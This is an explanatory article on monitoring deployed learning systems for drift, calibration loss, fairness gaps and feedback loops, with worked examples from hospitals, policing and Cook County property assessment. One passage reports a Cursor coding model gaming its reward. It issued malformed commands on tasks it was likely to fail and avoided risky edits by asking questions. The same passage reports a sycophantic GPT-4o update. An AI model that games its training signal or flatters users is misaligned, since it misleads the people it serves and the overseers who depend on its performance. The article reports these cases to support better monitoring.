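# Monitoring and recalibrating learning systems whose behaviour and biases change over time

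## Why one approval is not enough

A learning system is software that produces its outputs using a model fitted to data, and its makers may refit that model after release. The model is a set of numbers that turns an input, such as a patient's record, into an output, such as a risk of illness. A simple risk score has a handful of these numbers, while a chatbot has many billions. Training is an automatic procedure that sets the numbers so that the outputs match past examples. Lenders use learning systems to judge applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and programmers use them to write code.

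A regulator, a hospital committee or the company's own staff usually tests a learning system before release and then approves it. The approval rests on evidence about one model at one time. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that by June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 1,450 medical devices that contain AI, under rules meant for products that stay largely unchanged in use. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) finds that such rules assume that a test at a fixed moment can establish safety and that performance then holds steady. Neither assumption is secure for a learning system, because its makers may change the model, and even if they don't, conditions may change so that the training data no longer reflect them.

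### Locked, periodically updated and continuously learning systems

A locked system keeps the same model after release until someone deliberately replaces it. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) quotes the FDA's definition, an algorithm "that provides the same result each time the same input is applied". With the American FICO credit score, for example, a borrower's score changes because the credit record changes, while the formula stays the same. FICO (2009) announced that version 8 of the score would reach all three national credit bureaus that July. Versions 9 and 10 have followed, but version 8 is still the most widely used, according to myFICO's *FICO® Scores Versions*, and mortgage lenders typically use even older versions. Each lender decides whether and when to upgrade.

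Developers of a periodically updated system refit it in batches and test each new version before releasing it. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT this way. In the model's first year, the company released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Each update combined many small changes that staff had first tried separately.

A continuously learning system is updated every hour, day or month with data from its own use. Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor, suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe how they train it on which suggestions people accept and reject. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next takes one and a half to two hours.

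(The word "adaptive" causes some confusion here. Burgon and colleagues keep it for systems that change in distinct versions, while *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) applies it to medical systems that go on learning in the clinic.)

### What the approval covers

One line describes all of these systems:

next model = update rule (current model, new data)

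In symbols, M₁ = U(M₀, D₀), where M₀ is the model at release, D₀ the data that arrive next, and U the procedure that turns the two into a new model. For a locked system U hands back M₀ whatever the data. For the others the formula repeats, so that after two rounds

M₂ = U(U(M₀, D₀), D₁).

Testing M₀ covers only one term of that expression. At two hours a round, a system running day and night would go through about 360 rounds in a month, and the rule and the data would shape each one.

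Tab shows how much the reward rule can affect a model's behaviour. In a simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, the model receives a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects one, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model to show a suggestion whenever p exceeds 25%. If the rewards were 0.5 and −0.5 instead, the threshold would be 50%. Two companies could start from the same model, collect the same clicks, and end up with one assistant that offers a suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance and another that withholds it.

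Knowing the rule is still not enough, because the future data are unknown. The FDA has moved towards reviewing the rule itself. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit in advance its planned changes, its method for developing and checking them, and an assessment of their impact. Such a plan can limit what U may do with future data, but it can't reveal what those data will be, especially when a feedback loop lets the system's outputs change the data it receives.

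Retesting each version may not show whether an update helped, because the test data usually change along with the model. Burgon and colleagues give a toy example in which a system scores 0.6 at release and 0.8 after an update, each time on the test set then in use. If the old model also scores 0.8 on the new test set, the update made no difference and the new cases are just easier. The whole gain comes from the update if the old model still scores 0.6 there. Distinguishing the two requires keeping the old model and running it on the new data.

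### Three kinds of drift

A locked system avoids the problem with U but still has the problem with D. The draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), says that a model's outputs can become less accurate "even though the model(s) have not changed". The general term for this is drift, meaning a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes, or the relation between them that alters how well a model works. In the notation below, X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome, and P for how often something occurs.

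Drift in inputs is a change in P(X), the mix of cases that the system receives. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) imagine a website with a model that predicts which customers will leave. A marketing campaign brings in older shoppers, so the share of visits from younger ones falls. If people of each age behave as before, the model's predictions stay as good as they were, and Leest and colleagues count the change as harmless. It would do harm if the training data included few customers like the new ones.

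Drift in outcome rates is a change in how common the outcome is, written P(Y). Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the chest X-rays that show pneumonia and 10% of those that don't. In summer, 50 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia. The classifier flags 45 of these and 95 of the other 950, so about 32% of flagged X-rays show pneumonia. In winter, 100 of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia. The classifier flags 90 of these and 90 of the other 900, so the share rises to 50%. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray in both seasons, but a doctor who still reads a flag as a 32% risk will underestimate the danger in winter.

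Drift in the relation, which engineers call concept drift, is a change in P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome for a given input. For example, myFICO points out that an old formula would overstate the risk of ordinary borrowing today, because people use credit far more often than they once did. The same credit record now indicates less risk. The pneumonia case also changes P(Y | X), as the two percentages show, but the change is regular enough that a simple correction for the new disease rate can undo it. When the meaning of the inputs has changed, no such correction is available, and someone has to learn the new relation from new outcomes.

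These changes can look alike in the data. In the website example, the campaign, a competitor's sale that really alters how young people shop, and a fault in the software that records visits would all produce the same drop in visits. The right response is to wait if the cause is the campaign, retrain if it is the sale, and repair the pipeline if it is the fault.

### Calibration, the O:E ratio and the fairness gap

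Judging whether drift has done harm requires a measure of how well the model works. For systems that output a risk, the natural measure is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. For example, about 10% of the cases given a 10% risk should have the outcome. A quick summary of calibration is the O:E ratio, which divides the number of outcomes observed by the number expected, which is the sum of all the predicted risks. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk.

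The arithmetic here and later uses an invented hospital that discharges 10,000 patients a month, 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. A model gives every patient a 10% risk of readmission, which is correct at first.

| Group | Discharges a month | Predicted risk | Expected readmissions | Observed readmissions | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 10% | 900 | 900 | 1.0 |
| B | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
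| All | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |

Good calibration is not enough on its own, because a model that gives every patient the same score can be well calibrated and still be unable to identify those who most need help. An observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 1 also doesn't prove good calibration, since overestimates for some patients can cancel underestimates for others.

That cancelling is why groups need to be looked at separately. Ferrara (2026) stresses in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model can be accurate on average and still systematically fail a particular group. The fairness gap is the difference between two groups in a chosen performance measure, and fairness drift is a change in that gap after release. In the invented hospital, the gap in O:E ratio starts at zero. Group B accounts for only a tenth of the expected readmissions, so any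 later rise in its ratio will raise the hospital's overall ratio by only a tenth as much.

The choice of measure matters because some measures ignore outcomes. Statistical parity, a common standard that Ferrara lists, requires only equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The hospital's model meets it because both groups get the same score, and would still meet it however many patients from group B came back. The O:E ratio accounts for outcomes, but its estimates are noisy for small groups, and Ferrara warns that auditors who compare such figures with a fixed threshold raise false alarms.

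### Stale or unpredictable

Regulators have for some years called the resulting dilemma the update problem. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes it in medicine: if regulators approve a system that learns, they may expose patients to risks that develop after release, but if they approve only locked systems, they give up much of the benefit that learning could bring.

The case against simply locking every algorithm is strong. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* argues that a locked algorithm is not safer in itself, since one trained on outdated data can mislead care in the same way every time. Lee and colleagues cite models for acute kidney injury whose calibration drifted, which can happen without any retraining. In a controlled experiment, Burgon and colleagues retrained an X-ray classifier four times while gradually replacing one patient population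 with another, and repeated the process 25 times. Performance held roughly steady when every layer of the model could change, but fell step by step when they froze all but the last layer. The experiment isolates freezing as the cause of the decline, but because the population shift was simulated, it doesn't show how fast a hospital's own system will age.

Learning systems fail in less predictable ways. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding model at Cursor that gets a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, this training made the model's edits survive in users' code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. It also taught the model two bad habits. The team had been discarding any training example in which the model issued a malformed command, so the model learned to issue malformed commands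 on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a penalty. Later, it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward rule never penalised it for code it had not written. The team caught this through monitoring and changed the rule.

They argue that such cheating is harder to hide in live use than in a simulation, because real users complain. That holds only to the extent that the reward captures what users want over time. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, in which users' approval was part of the problem, is a reason for doubt. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well in the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency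 to flatter and agree, and went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April, after finding that the model was validating doubts and fuelling anger as well as flattering users.

*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China allows only locked medical systems in use. Whether regulators should require this is disputed, but either way someone has to monitor the systems. The safety principle in the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles was an early statement of that aim. It calls for AI systems to be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", and verifiably so where feasible. Conn (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected researchers' reactions to it. John Havens of the engineering body IEEE thought the phrase about operational lifetime mattered more than "safe and secure", which nobody would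 oppose. The psychologist Joshua Greene was unsure what "verifiably" could mean. He said that mathematical proof might be impossible, and that steps that only make a good outcome likely might not be enough where there is a small risk of catastrophe.

Before release, the people responsible try to foresee how bias could arise, from the data or from the way staff will use the system, and test for it. The test results become the baseline for monitoring, which covers each group as well as the total. If they find a real change, they correct it, perhaps by recalibration, which adjusts the outputs to match recent outcomes without refitting the whole model. Any new version must pass a test, called an update gate, before it replaces the current one. They then revise the system's safety level, a grade that sets the required evidence and safeguards according to the harm the system could do, and resume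 monitoring with the new version.

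## How bias grows when the world changes

A fairness gap can develop in a model even if nobody changes it. The model keeps making predictions suited to the conditions when it was approved, so if conditions change faster for one group than for another, it will serve that group worse. Changing conditions can also close or reverse a gap. *KAISEN* (2026) observes that most audits examine a model at a single point in time. Such audits would miss these changes. To foresee bias, a team has to consider both how the training data represented each group and how that group's circumstances may change.

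### What an average can mask

In the invented hospital, the observed readmission rate later rises from 10% to 11% in group A and from 10% to 20% in group B, while the model still predicts a 10% risk for every patient.

| Group | Discharges a month | Expected readmissions | Observed readmissions | O:E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 900 | 990 | 1.10 |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,190 | 1.19 |

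The gap in O:E ratio has gone from zero to 0.9. Staff who check only the bottom row find 19% more readmissions than predicted and might decide that the problem can wait. Yet patients in group B are coming back twice as often as the model predicts. The overall ratio is an average of the two groups, weighted by their expected readmissions:

0.9 × 1.10 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.19

The overall figure would also be 1.19 if both groups had drifted to a rate of 11.9%, with no fairness gap between them. Nobody can use that figure to tell the two situations apart.

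An average can hide a decline even in a large group. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, the kind that treats many patients who can't pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. Part of the cause was that the two hospitals extracted one input, the number of emergency visits, from their records differently. Once the team corrected the extraction, changes in the inputs no longer produced a significant drop in any subgroup. A single hospital could suddenly introduce the same fault by replacing its record software.

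Automatic monitors that follow only overall figures can also miss drift that harms particular subgroups. In tests reported in *E-FairDrift*, a monitor that tracked subgroups detected harmful drift in 77% of data streams with severe shifts, far more than one that tracked only overall figures.

An average can also move when performance has held steady for the original patients. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal behaviour. In the first year, staff would have had to screen a monthly median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. After the centre began applying the model to a much broader population in February 2021, the median was 136 overall but 22 among the original kinds of patients. Davis and colleagues defined fairness drift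 as "differential performance drift across subpopulations" and left open when such drift should lead a hospital to pause a tool.

### Why two measures can disagree

Whether a gap has opened may depend on the measure used. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) analyses what happens when an outcome, such as an illness, becomes more common in one group and nothing else changes. The model's input data for people with the illness follow the same pattern as before, and so do the data for people without it.

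Take the pneumonia classifier from the previous section, which flags 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. Suppose that 5% of patients in each of two groups have pneumonia at first, and that the rate in the second group then rises to 10%. If π is a group's rate of pneumonia, then

share of patients flagged = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)

share of flagged patients who are ill = 0.9π / (0.9π + 0.1(1 − π))

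| Measure | First group (5% ill) | Second group (10% ill) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| All patients flagged | 14% | 18% | 4 points |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 32% | 50% | 18 points |

An auditor who requires equal error rates (equalised odds) finds nothing wrong in the first two rows. An auditor who requires statistical parity finds a gap of 4 points in the third row. A doctor who wants a flag to mean the same thing for every patient finds a gap of 18 points. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful classifier can keep statistical parity through such a change only by coincidence. Here the flagged share rises by 0.8 points for every point the pneumonia rate rises, so parity would last only if the rate rose equally in both groups.

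Equalised odds is durable partly because it ignores how common the outcome is. The invented hospital's model meets both equalised odds and statistical parity by giving everyone the same score, even though readmissions in group B have doubled.

The proof also assumes that ill and healthy patients each look the same as they did before. When the relation between inputs and outcome changes, error rates can change too. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When the Past Misleads*, studied 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in a southern US state between 2010 and 2021. They trained models to predict which students would return for a second year, and compared performance across four groups defined by sex and minority status. Performance gaps were larger where the relation between inputs and outcome had changed more for some groups than for others (p = .002). Unequal changes in the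 inputs alone did not predict the gaps (p = .916), and no group fared worst at every college.

A simulation in the same study suggests why. When the relation changed for one group but not the other, adding older data to the training set made the model fit the stable group more closely, so predictions improved for that group and got worse for the other. The study varied how much old data went into training, so it doesn't measure how a single fixed model ages.

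### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tracked fixed models over time. Their data covered 1,739,666 surgical cases at US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities. They trained three models on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. Race was not an input. They then ran the models on records from 2014 to 2023 and compared Black with white patients, and women with men, every quarter.

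They left one version of each model unchanged and updated another. For the updated version, they compared predicted risks with recent outcomes using a calibration curve that was adjusted after each new case. When a drift detector found that errors were growing, it selected the recent cases that reflected the new pattern. A statistical test then used those cases to choose between keeping the model and applying one of three forms of recalibration, with a preference for the mildest. Over the decade, they recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Following current practice, every step used the whole population, without checking the groups separately.

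Without updates, all three models lost accuracy and calibration, and the readmission model lost the most. The updates stabilised calibration in all three but restored accuracy only in the readmission model. The gaps between groups did not follow a simple pattern. In the table, accuracy is the share of patients on the correct side of a cut-off, and calibration error is the average distance between predicted and observed risk.

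| Groups | Measure | Model | Gap without updates | Gap with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | Accuracy | Pneumonia | Widened | Widened |
| Black and white | Accuracy | Readmission | Stable | Stable |
| Black and white | Calibration error | All three | Mostly stable | Mostly stable |
| Women and men | Accuracy | Readmission | Widened | Returned almost to its first size |
| Women and men | Accuracy | Mortality | Widened | Widened less |
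| Women and men | Accuracy | Pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Women and men | Calibration error | Pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, and later wider than without updates |

Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration stayed steady for women and got worse for men, which narrowed the calibration gap between them. The accuracy gap widened over the same years. A hospital that tracked only the calibration gap would have reported progress on fairness, even though calibration hadn't improved for either group. Updating the model improved calibration more for men than for women, so the gap was wider than it would have been without updates, but this doesn't mean that women were worse off.

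Davis and colleagues think group size is the likely reason. Men accounted for 1,580,989 cases and women for 158,677, so an update fitted to everyone is fitted mostly to men. Singh and colleagues found a worse result when they took a Nebraska model that predicts who has public health insurance and applied it in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised its overall score for ranking people correctly from 69.2 to 73.0, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. But in one subgroup the retrained model scored 41.8, although the estimate is rough (24.6 to 59.2). An update limited to the people and variables most affected by the move scored 74.8 overall and 66.4 in that subgroup.

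Changing complication rates can't fully explain what happened to the surgical models. Specificity, the share of patients without a complication whom the model doesn't flag, drifted along with accuracy, and the gap between women and men widened on both measures. Asiaee and Aryan's result implies that specificity would have held steady if the rates alone had changed. Something about the patients or their records must also have changed.

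A wider gap can also disadvantage a group one would not expect. In 2013 the models were already 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women, who had fewer complications, than for men. Yet the share of readmissions they caught was 14 points lower for women than for men, and the share of pneumonias was 18 points lower. For pneumonia, accuracy began 1.3 points higher for Black patients than for white patients, but then fell faster for Black patients.

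The study was exploratory and tested many trends without correcting for multiple comparisons, though it used a stricter threshold than usual (p < .01). Its estimates for women were imprecise, and it included too few patients of other races to analyse. It is good evidence that gaps move in several directions, but its estimates of how much any one gap moved are less reliable.

### One algorithm in three housing markets

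*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studies the property assessment system in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The assessor sets home values every three years, and owners pay property tax on them. The values stay fixed between assessments, while sale prices show how inaccurate they have become. The county had long valued cheap homes at a higher fraction of their price than expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid tax at a higher effective rate.

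The gap between two homes' ratios of assessed value to sale price can change even when the assessments don't. Suppose the assessor values a cheap home at $120,000 when it would sell for $100,000, and an expensive home at exactly its price. Their ratios are 1.2 and 1.0. If the cheap home's price rises to $120,000 and the expensive home's price stays the same, both ratios are 1.0 and the gap has closed. If the cheap home's price then rises to $150,000, its ratio falls to 0.8 and the gap has reversed.

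The county replaced its old formulas and undocumented manual adjustments with a machine-learning model and richer location data. It introduced the new system in Chicago in 2021, in the northern suburbs in 2022 and in the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu measured unfairness by the slope of the assessment ratio against sale price, both on a logarithmic scale. A slope of zero is ideal, and a negative slope means the county overvalues cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Chicago's slope in 2020 was −0.43. At that slope, if two homes are in the same township and their neighbourhoods have the same minority share, the one that sells for twice as much has a ratio about 26% lower.

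To separate the new system's effect from the market's, Liu compared the change in Chicago's slope with the change over the same period in suburbs that the system had not yet reached. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the reform the slopes would have changed by the same amount in both places. Liu used data on 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022.

In Chicago the slope rose by an average of 0.216 over the next two years, which removed about half of the unfairness. The change came in the first quarter and lasted. It was worth roughly $660 a year in tax to the owner of a $200,000 home, relative to the owner of a $543,000 home. The average valuation error fell from 40% to 28%. The statistical support is moderate because the comparison involves only three areas. The p-value is 0.03 in the analysis that also accounts for neighbourhood racial composition and 0.08 in the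 simpler one.

The same system did not detectably improve price fairness in either set of suburbs. The northern suburbs had little to correct, since their average error was already 17% and their slope was about half as steep as Chicago's. The lack of improvement in the southern suburbs is more puzzling, because their slope in 2017 was −0.46, as bad as Chicago's.

Changes in the housing market explain most of this. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. By 2020, with the 2017 values still in force, the slope had moved from −0.46 to −0.38. The slope between neighbourhoods, which compares their averages instead of individual homes, went from −0.23 in 2017 to −0.05 in 2020. It changed slightly at that year's reassessment and reached +0.05 in 2022, so the gap between cheap and expensive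 neighbourhoods had reversed before the new system arrived. Frozen values can also worsen the bias, as in the northern suburbs, where the overall slope steepened from −0.21 to −0.30 between the 2022 and 2025 reassessments.

The southern boom then stalled, and prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods rose by only 4% in 2023, after rising by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022. The new system valued each neighbourhood at roughly the level its prices had reached, and these values turned out too high where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, where prices in cheap neighbourhoods kept rising, the same method set values too low for those neighbourhoods, which reduced the old unfairness.

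Liu directly measured the drift under frozen values and the overvaluation of fast-rising southern neighbourhoods. The study supports, but does not establish, an explanation for why the 2023 reassessment made southern values no more accurate. Liu built substitute models on the assessor's archived data, not having tested the county's own, and found that a flexible one did 0.7 percentage points worse than a simple regression once the trend broke. The gain in Chicago cannot be attributed to any one part of the reform, because the model, the data and the review practices changed together. The county's housing boom was a single episode, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

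An auditor would have praised the algorithm after examining only Chicago, but called it useless after examining only the southern suburbs. Liu therefore suggests auditing when the market moves instead of on fixed dates.

### Foreseeing which gap will move

These cases suggest a procedure that a team can follow before release and repeat whenever the system's use changes.

1. List the groups. Start with those that law or policy protects, then add groups defined by site, neighbourhood or price, and combinations of these. Record each group's size and its present result on every fairness measure in use. Include people whom the system doesn't score yet but soon may.
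2. For each group, ask what could change faster than for everyone else. It might be the way staff record the inputs, the frequency of the outcome, the meaning of the inputs, or the make-up of the group itself.
3. Name an early sign, something that a particular person can observe before the outcomes are known. Write down which measure should move if the sign appears, and in which direction.

| Group | What could change faster | Early sign |
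|---|---|---|
| Women having surgery at veterans' hospitals | Their number and their mix of operations | A rising share of cases (7.6% in 2013, 11.5% in 2023) |
| Patients with many emergency visits | How the hospital counts those visits | A jump in the average count after a software change |
| Patients in newly added clinics | Who receives a score | A sudden rise in the number of patients scored |
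| Owners in cheap neighbourhoods | House prices | Sale prices in cheap and expensive areas moving apart |
| Group B in the invented hospital | Access to care after discharge | More missed follow-up appointments |

If the invented hospital counts readmissions within 30 days, it has to wait a month after each discharge for the result. A rise in missed appointments in group B could alert staff to a possible problem weeks earlier. That would justify examining the group's outcomes but not yet changing the model, since patients who miss appointments may not be readmitted.

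## How a system distorts the data it learns from

Many systems affect their surroundings more than the Cook County assessor's algorithm, which had little effect on house prices. A policing program affects where officers look for crime, a hospital model affects which patients doctors treat, and a coding assistant affects what programmers see and react to. If developers retrain such a system on what happens next, they create a feedback loop. The distortion in the data can grow with each update, and the new data may seem to confirm that the model was right.

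### Police records and patrols

Police databases contain only recorded crimes, and officers record more crime where they spend more time. In an invented example, two districts have equal amounts of crime, but one starts with 60 recorded incidents and the other with 40, perhaps because officers used to patrol the first more heavily. A program sends every patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, where officers find 10 a day, as they would in the other district. After ten days, the records stand at 160 and 40. The first district's share of recorded crime has risen from 60% to 80%, although its true share is 50%.

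In *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (Human Rights Data Analysis Group, 2016), Kristian Lum summarises a test of this mechanism that she and William Isaac ran. They applied PredPol, a real policing algorithm, to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. It would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, which already accounted for most of the records, although public health and census data suggested that people used drugs in many parts of the city. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* adds that the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, despite roughly equal estimated drug use. The test was a simulation, since Oakland's police had not used the algorithm this way, and it assumed that people commit drug crimes where they live.

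*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a less extreme rule than sending every patrol to the district with the larger record. Under this rule, the chance that a patrol visits a district equals that district's share of the record. The paper models the record as an urn of balls, with a different colour for each district. Each day the program draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the program adds another ball of that colour.

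When the two districts have equal crime, each district's long-run share of visits is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting counts. If those counts are 60 and 40, the first district's long-run share averages 60% and falls between 55% and 65% in about two runs out of three. More data doesn't correct the error, because each district produces new records in proportion to the visits it receives.

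A small difference in crime makes things much worse. Suppose a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. If s is B's share of the record, then

B's share of new records = 0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s))

At s = 50% the formula gives 52.4%, which is also B's true share of the crime. But the new records raise s, so B gets more patrols. At s = 60% the formula gives 62.3%. B's share of the new records is always higher than its share of the old ones, so s keeps climbing. Ensign and colleagues prove that it ends at 100%.

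Including crimes that residents report partly corrects the distortion, because these crimes enter the record regardless of where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues tested this with the Oakland data, comparing the district that had the most recorded incidents with the runner-up. Based on their estimates of drug use, the top district should receive 56.7% of patrols. It received 100% in the long run when only officers' discoveries counted. When residents' reports counted equally, their formula gives about 60%. When the top district is compared with a randomly chosen district that had only 7 recorded incidents, its correct share is 61% and the formula gives about 66%. These figures rest on the optimistic assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

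Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discounts incidents officers found because the program had sent them there. The program ignores a share of the incidents found in each district equal to that district's share of patrols, so if a district receives 90% of patrols, 90% of the incidents found there are ignored. Suppose patrols in the invented districts split 60:40 and find 6 and 4 incidents a day. The program keeps 40% of the 6 and 60% of the 4, which is 2.4 in each case. After ten days the records stand at about 84 and 64. The first district's share has fallen from 60% to 57% and will keep falling towards 50%.

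This works only if each district gets some patrols. If every patrol went to the district with the larger record, the program would discard every incident found in the first district and receive none from the second, so the record would stay at 60 and 40. A police force therefore has to keep sending some officers where the model predicts less crime.

Ensign and colleagues also applied the correction to PredPol's inputs, without changing the software. Over 300 simulated years, the uncorrected allocations varied wildly from run to run, while the corrected ones varied around the right value, though still with a lot of noise. The correction assumes that officers who visit a district find crime at its true rate. If they are quicker to record an offence in one district than in the other, that bias remains. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles stopped using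 PredPol in 2020 and that Santa Cruz and Oakland banned predictive policing.

### When successful treatment looks like a false alarm

Police data is distorted because it leaves out what officers don't see. A hospital's model can learn the wrong patterns even when the hospital records every outcome correctly, because treatment changes the outcomes.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of deteriorating. A model alerts the doctors, who treat all of them, and the risk falls to 10%. The model predicted that 40 patients would deteriorate and only 10 did, an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 0.25, so it seems to have overestimated the risk fourfold. A model retrained on these outcomes gives similar patients a 10% risk. If the ward sends alerts only above 20%, the alerts stop, and 40 of the next 100 such patients deteriorate. Retraining on those outcomes brings the alerts back, and the ward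 could keep alternating between treating these patients and leaving them untreated.

The damage depends on how often doctors act on the model's alerts. If they treat a fraction q of the flagged patients, the observed rate is (40 − 30q)%. This falls below the 20% cut-off only when q exceeds two-thirds, so retraining does the most harm on wards where staff follow the alerts most consistently.

A wrong prediction can also make itself come true. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which doctors decide not to offer a machine that takes over the work of the lungs to patients whose chance of survival is below 10%. A model gives a transplant patient a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. Retraining on such deaths lowers the prediction to 0%. Even if the machine improves enough to save these patients,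 the data will never show it, because they are not offered the machine.

The first simulations of feedback in hospital models dealt with errors of this kind. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom had died. Their model at first wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. They assumed that doctors would give up on every flagged patient, so they changed the flagged survivors' outcomes to death and updated the model. The share of survivors flagged kept rising with each update. A hospital that monitored only the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), would have missed this rise, because the AUC hardly changed when scores rose without much change in their order.

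Updating on only the newest data made the feedback loop worst, while keeping the original training data slowed it down. The effect was also smaller when doctors were more sceptical of the model. In a version that followed the records year by year, a regularly updated model did better than a fixed one when there was no feedback, but worse when there was. A later paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), points out that a silent trial, which runs the model in shadow mode, can't reveal the loop because nobody acts on the predictions, so they can't change any outcomes.

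Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated what happens when a model's correct warnings save patients and so look like false alarms in the data used to retrain it. They divided intensive-care records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death in one period, and simulated doctors using it in the next. For a chosen fraction of correct warnings, they changed the record from death to survival. With the model set to catch 90% of deaths and only 5% of correct warnings saving a life, one round of retraining produced a model that correctly identified 27% of survivors, compared with 44% when nobody acted on the warnings. The AUC was 0.74 instead of 0.82.

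The effect is surprisingly large for so few saved lives. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly cleared, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole effect. Results also varied widely from one period to the next. Averaged over all rounds, the model cleared 48% of survivors, compared with 60% without intervention.

One model can also distort the data that another learns from. In a second experiment, Vaid and colleagues built a new model to predict death, using records from hospitals that were assumed to be already using a model for kidney injury. Of 1,074 deaths, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings were assumed to prevent harm, 185 of the deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model correctly predicted survival for 54% of survivors instead of 63%. When two models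 ran side by side, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which summarises the published version.

The same difficulty arises when developers replace an old score. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) shows that a new score will be miscalibrated if its training data reflect actions that the old one prompted. Scotland's health service faced this risk with SPARRA, which predicts emergency hospital admissions. As *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains, family doctors could already see scores from version 3 when the developers built version 4. The new model might rate a patient as low-risk because a doctor had acted on that patient's earlier high score.

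More recent evidence from a working hospital suggests a smaller effect than Vaid and colleagues found. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration on medical wards at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act on those they agreed with. The simulation that best matched these observations assumed that alerts saved about 10% of the patients they correctly flagged, which is a rough estimate because it comes from 100 alerts at one hospital. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time.

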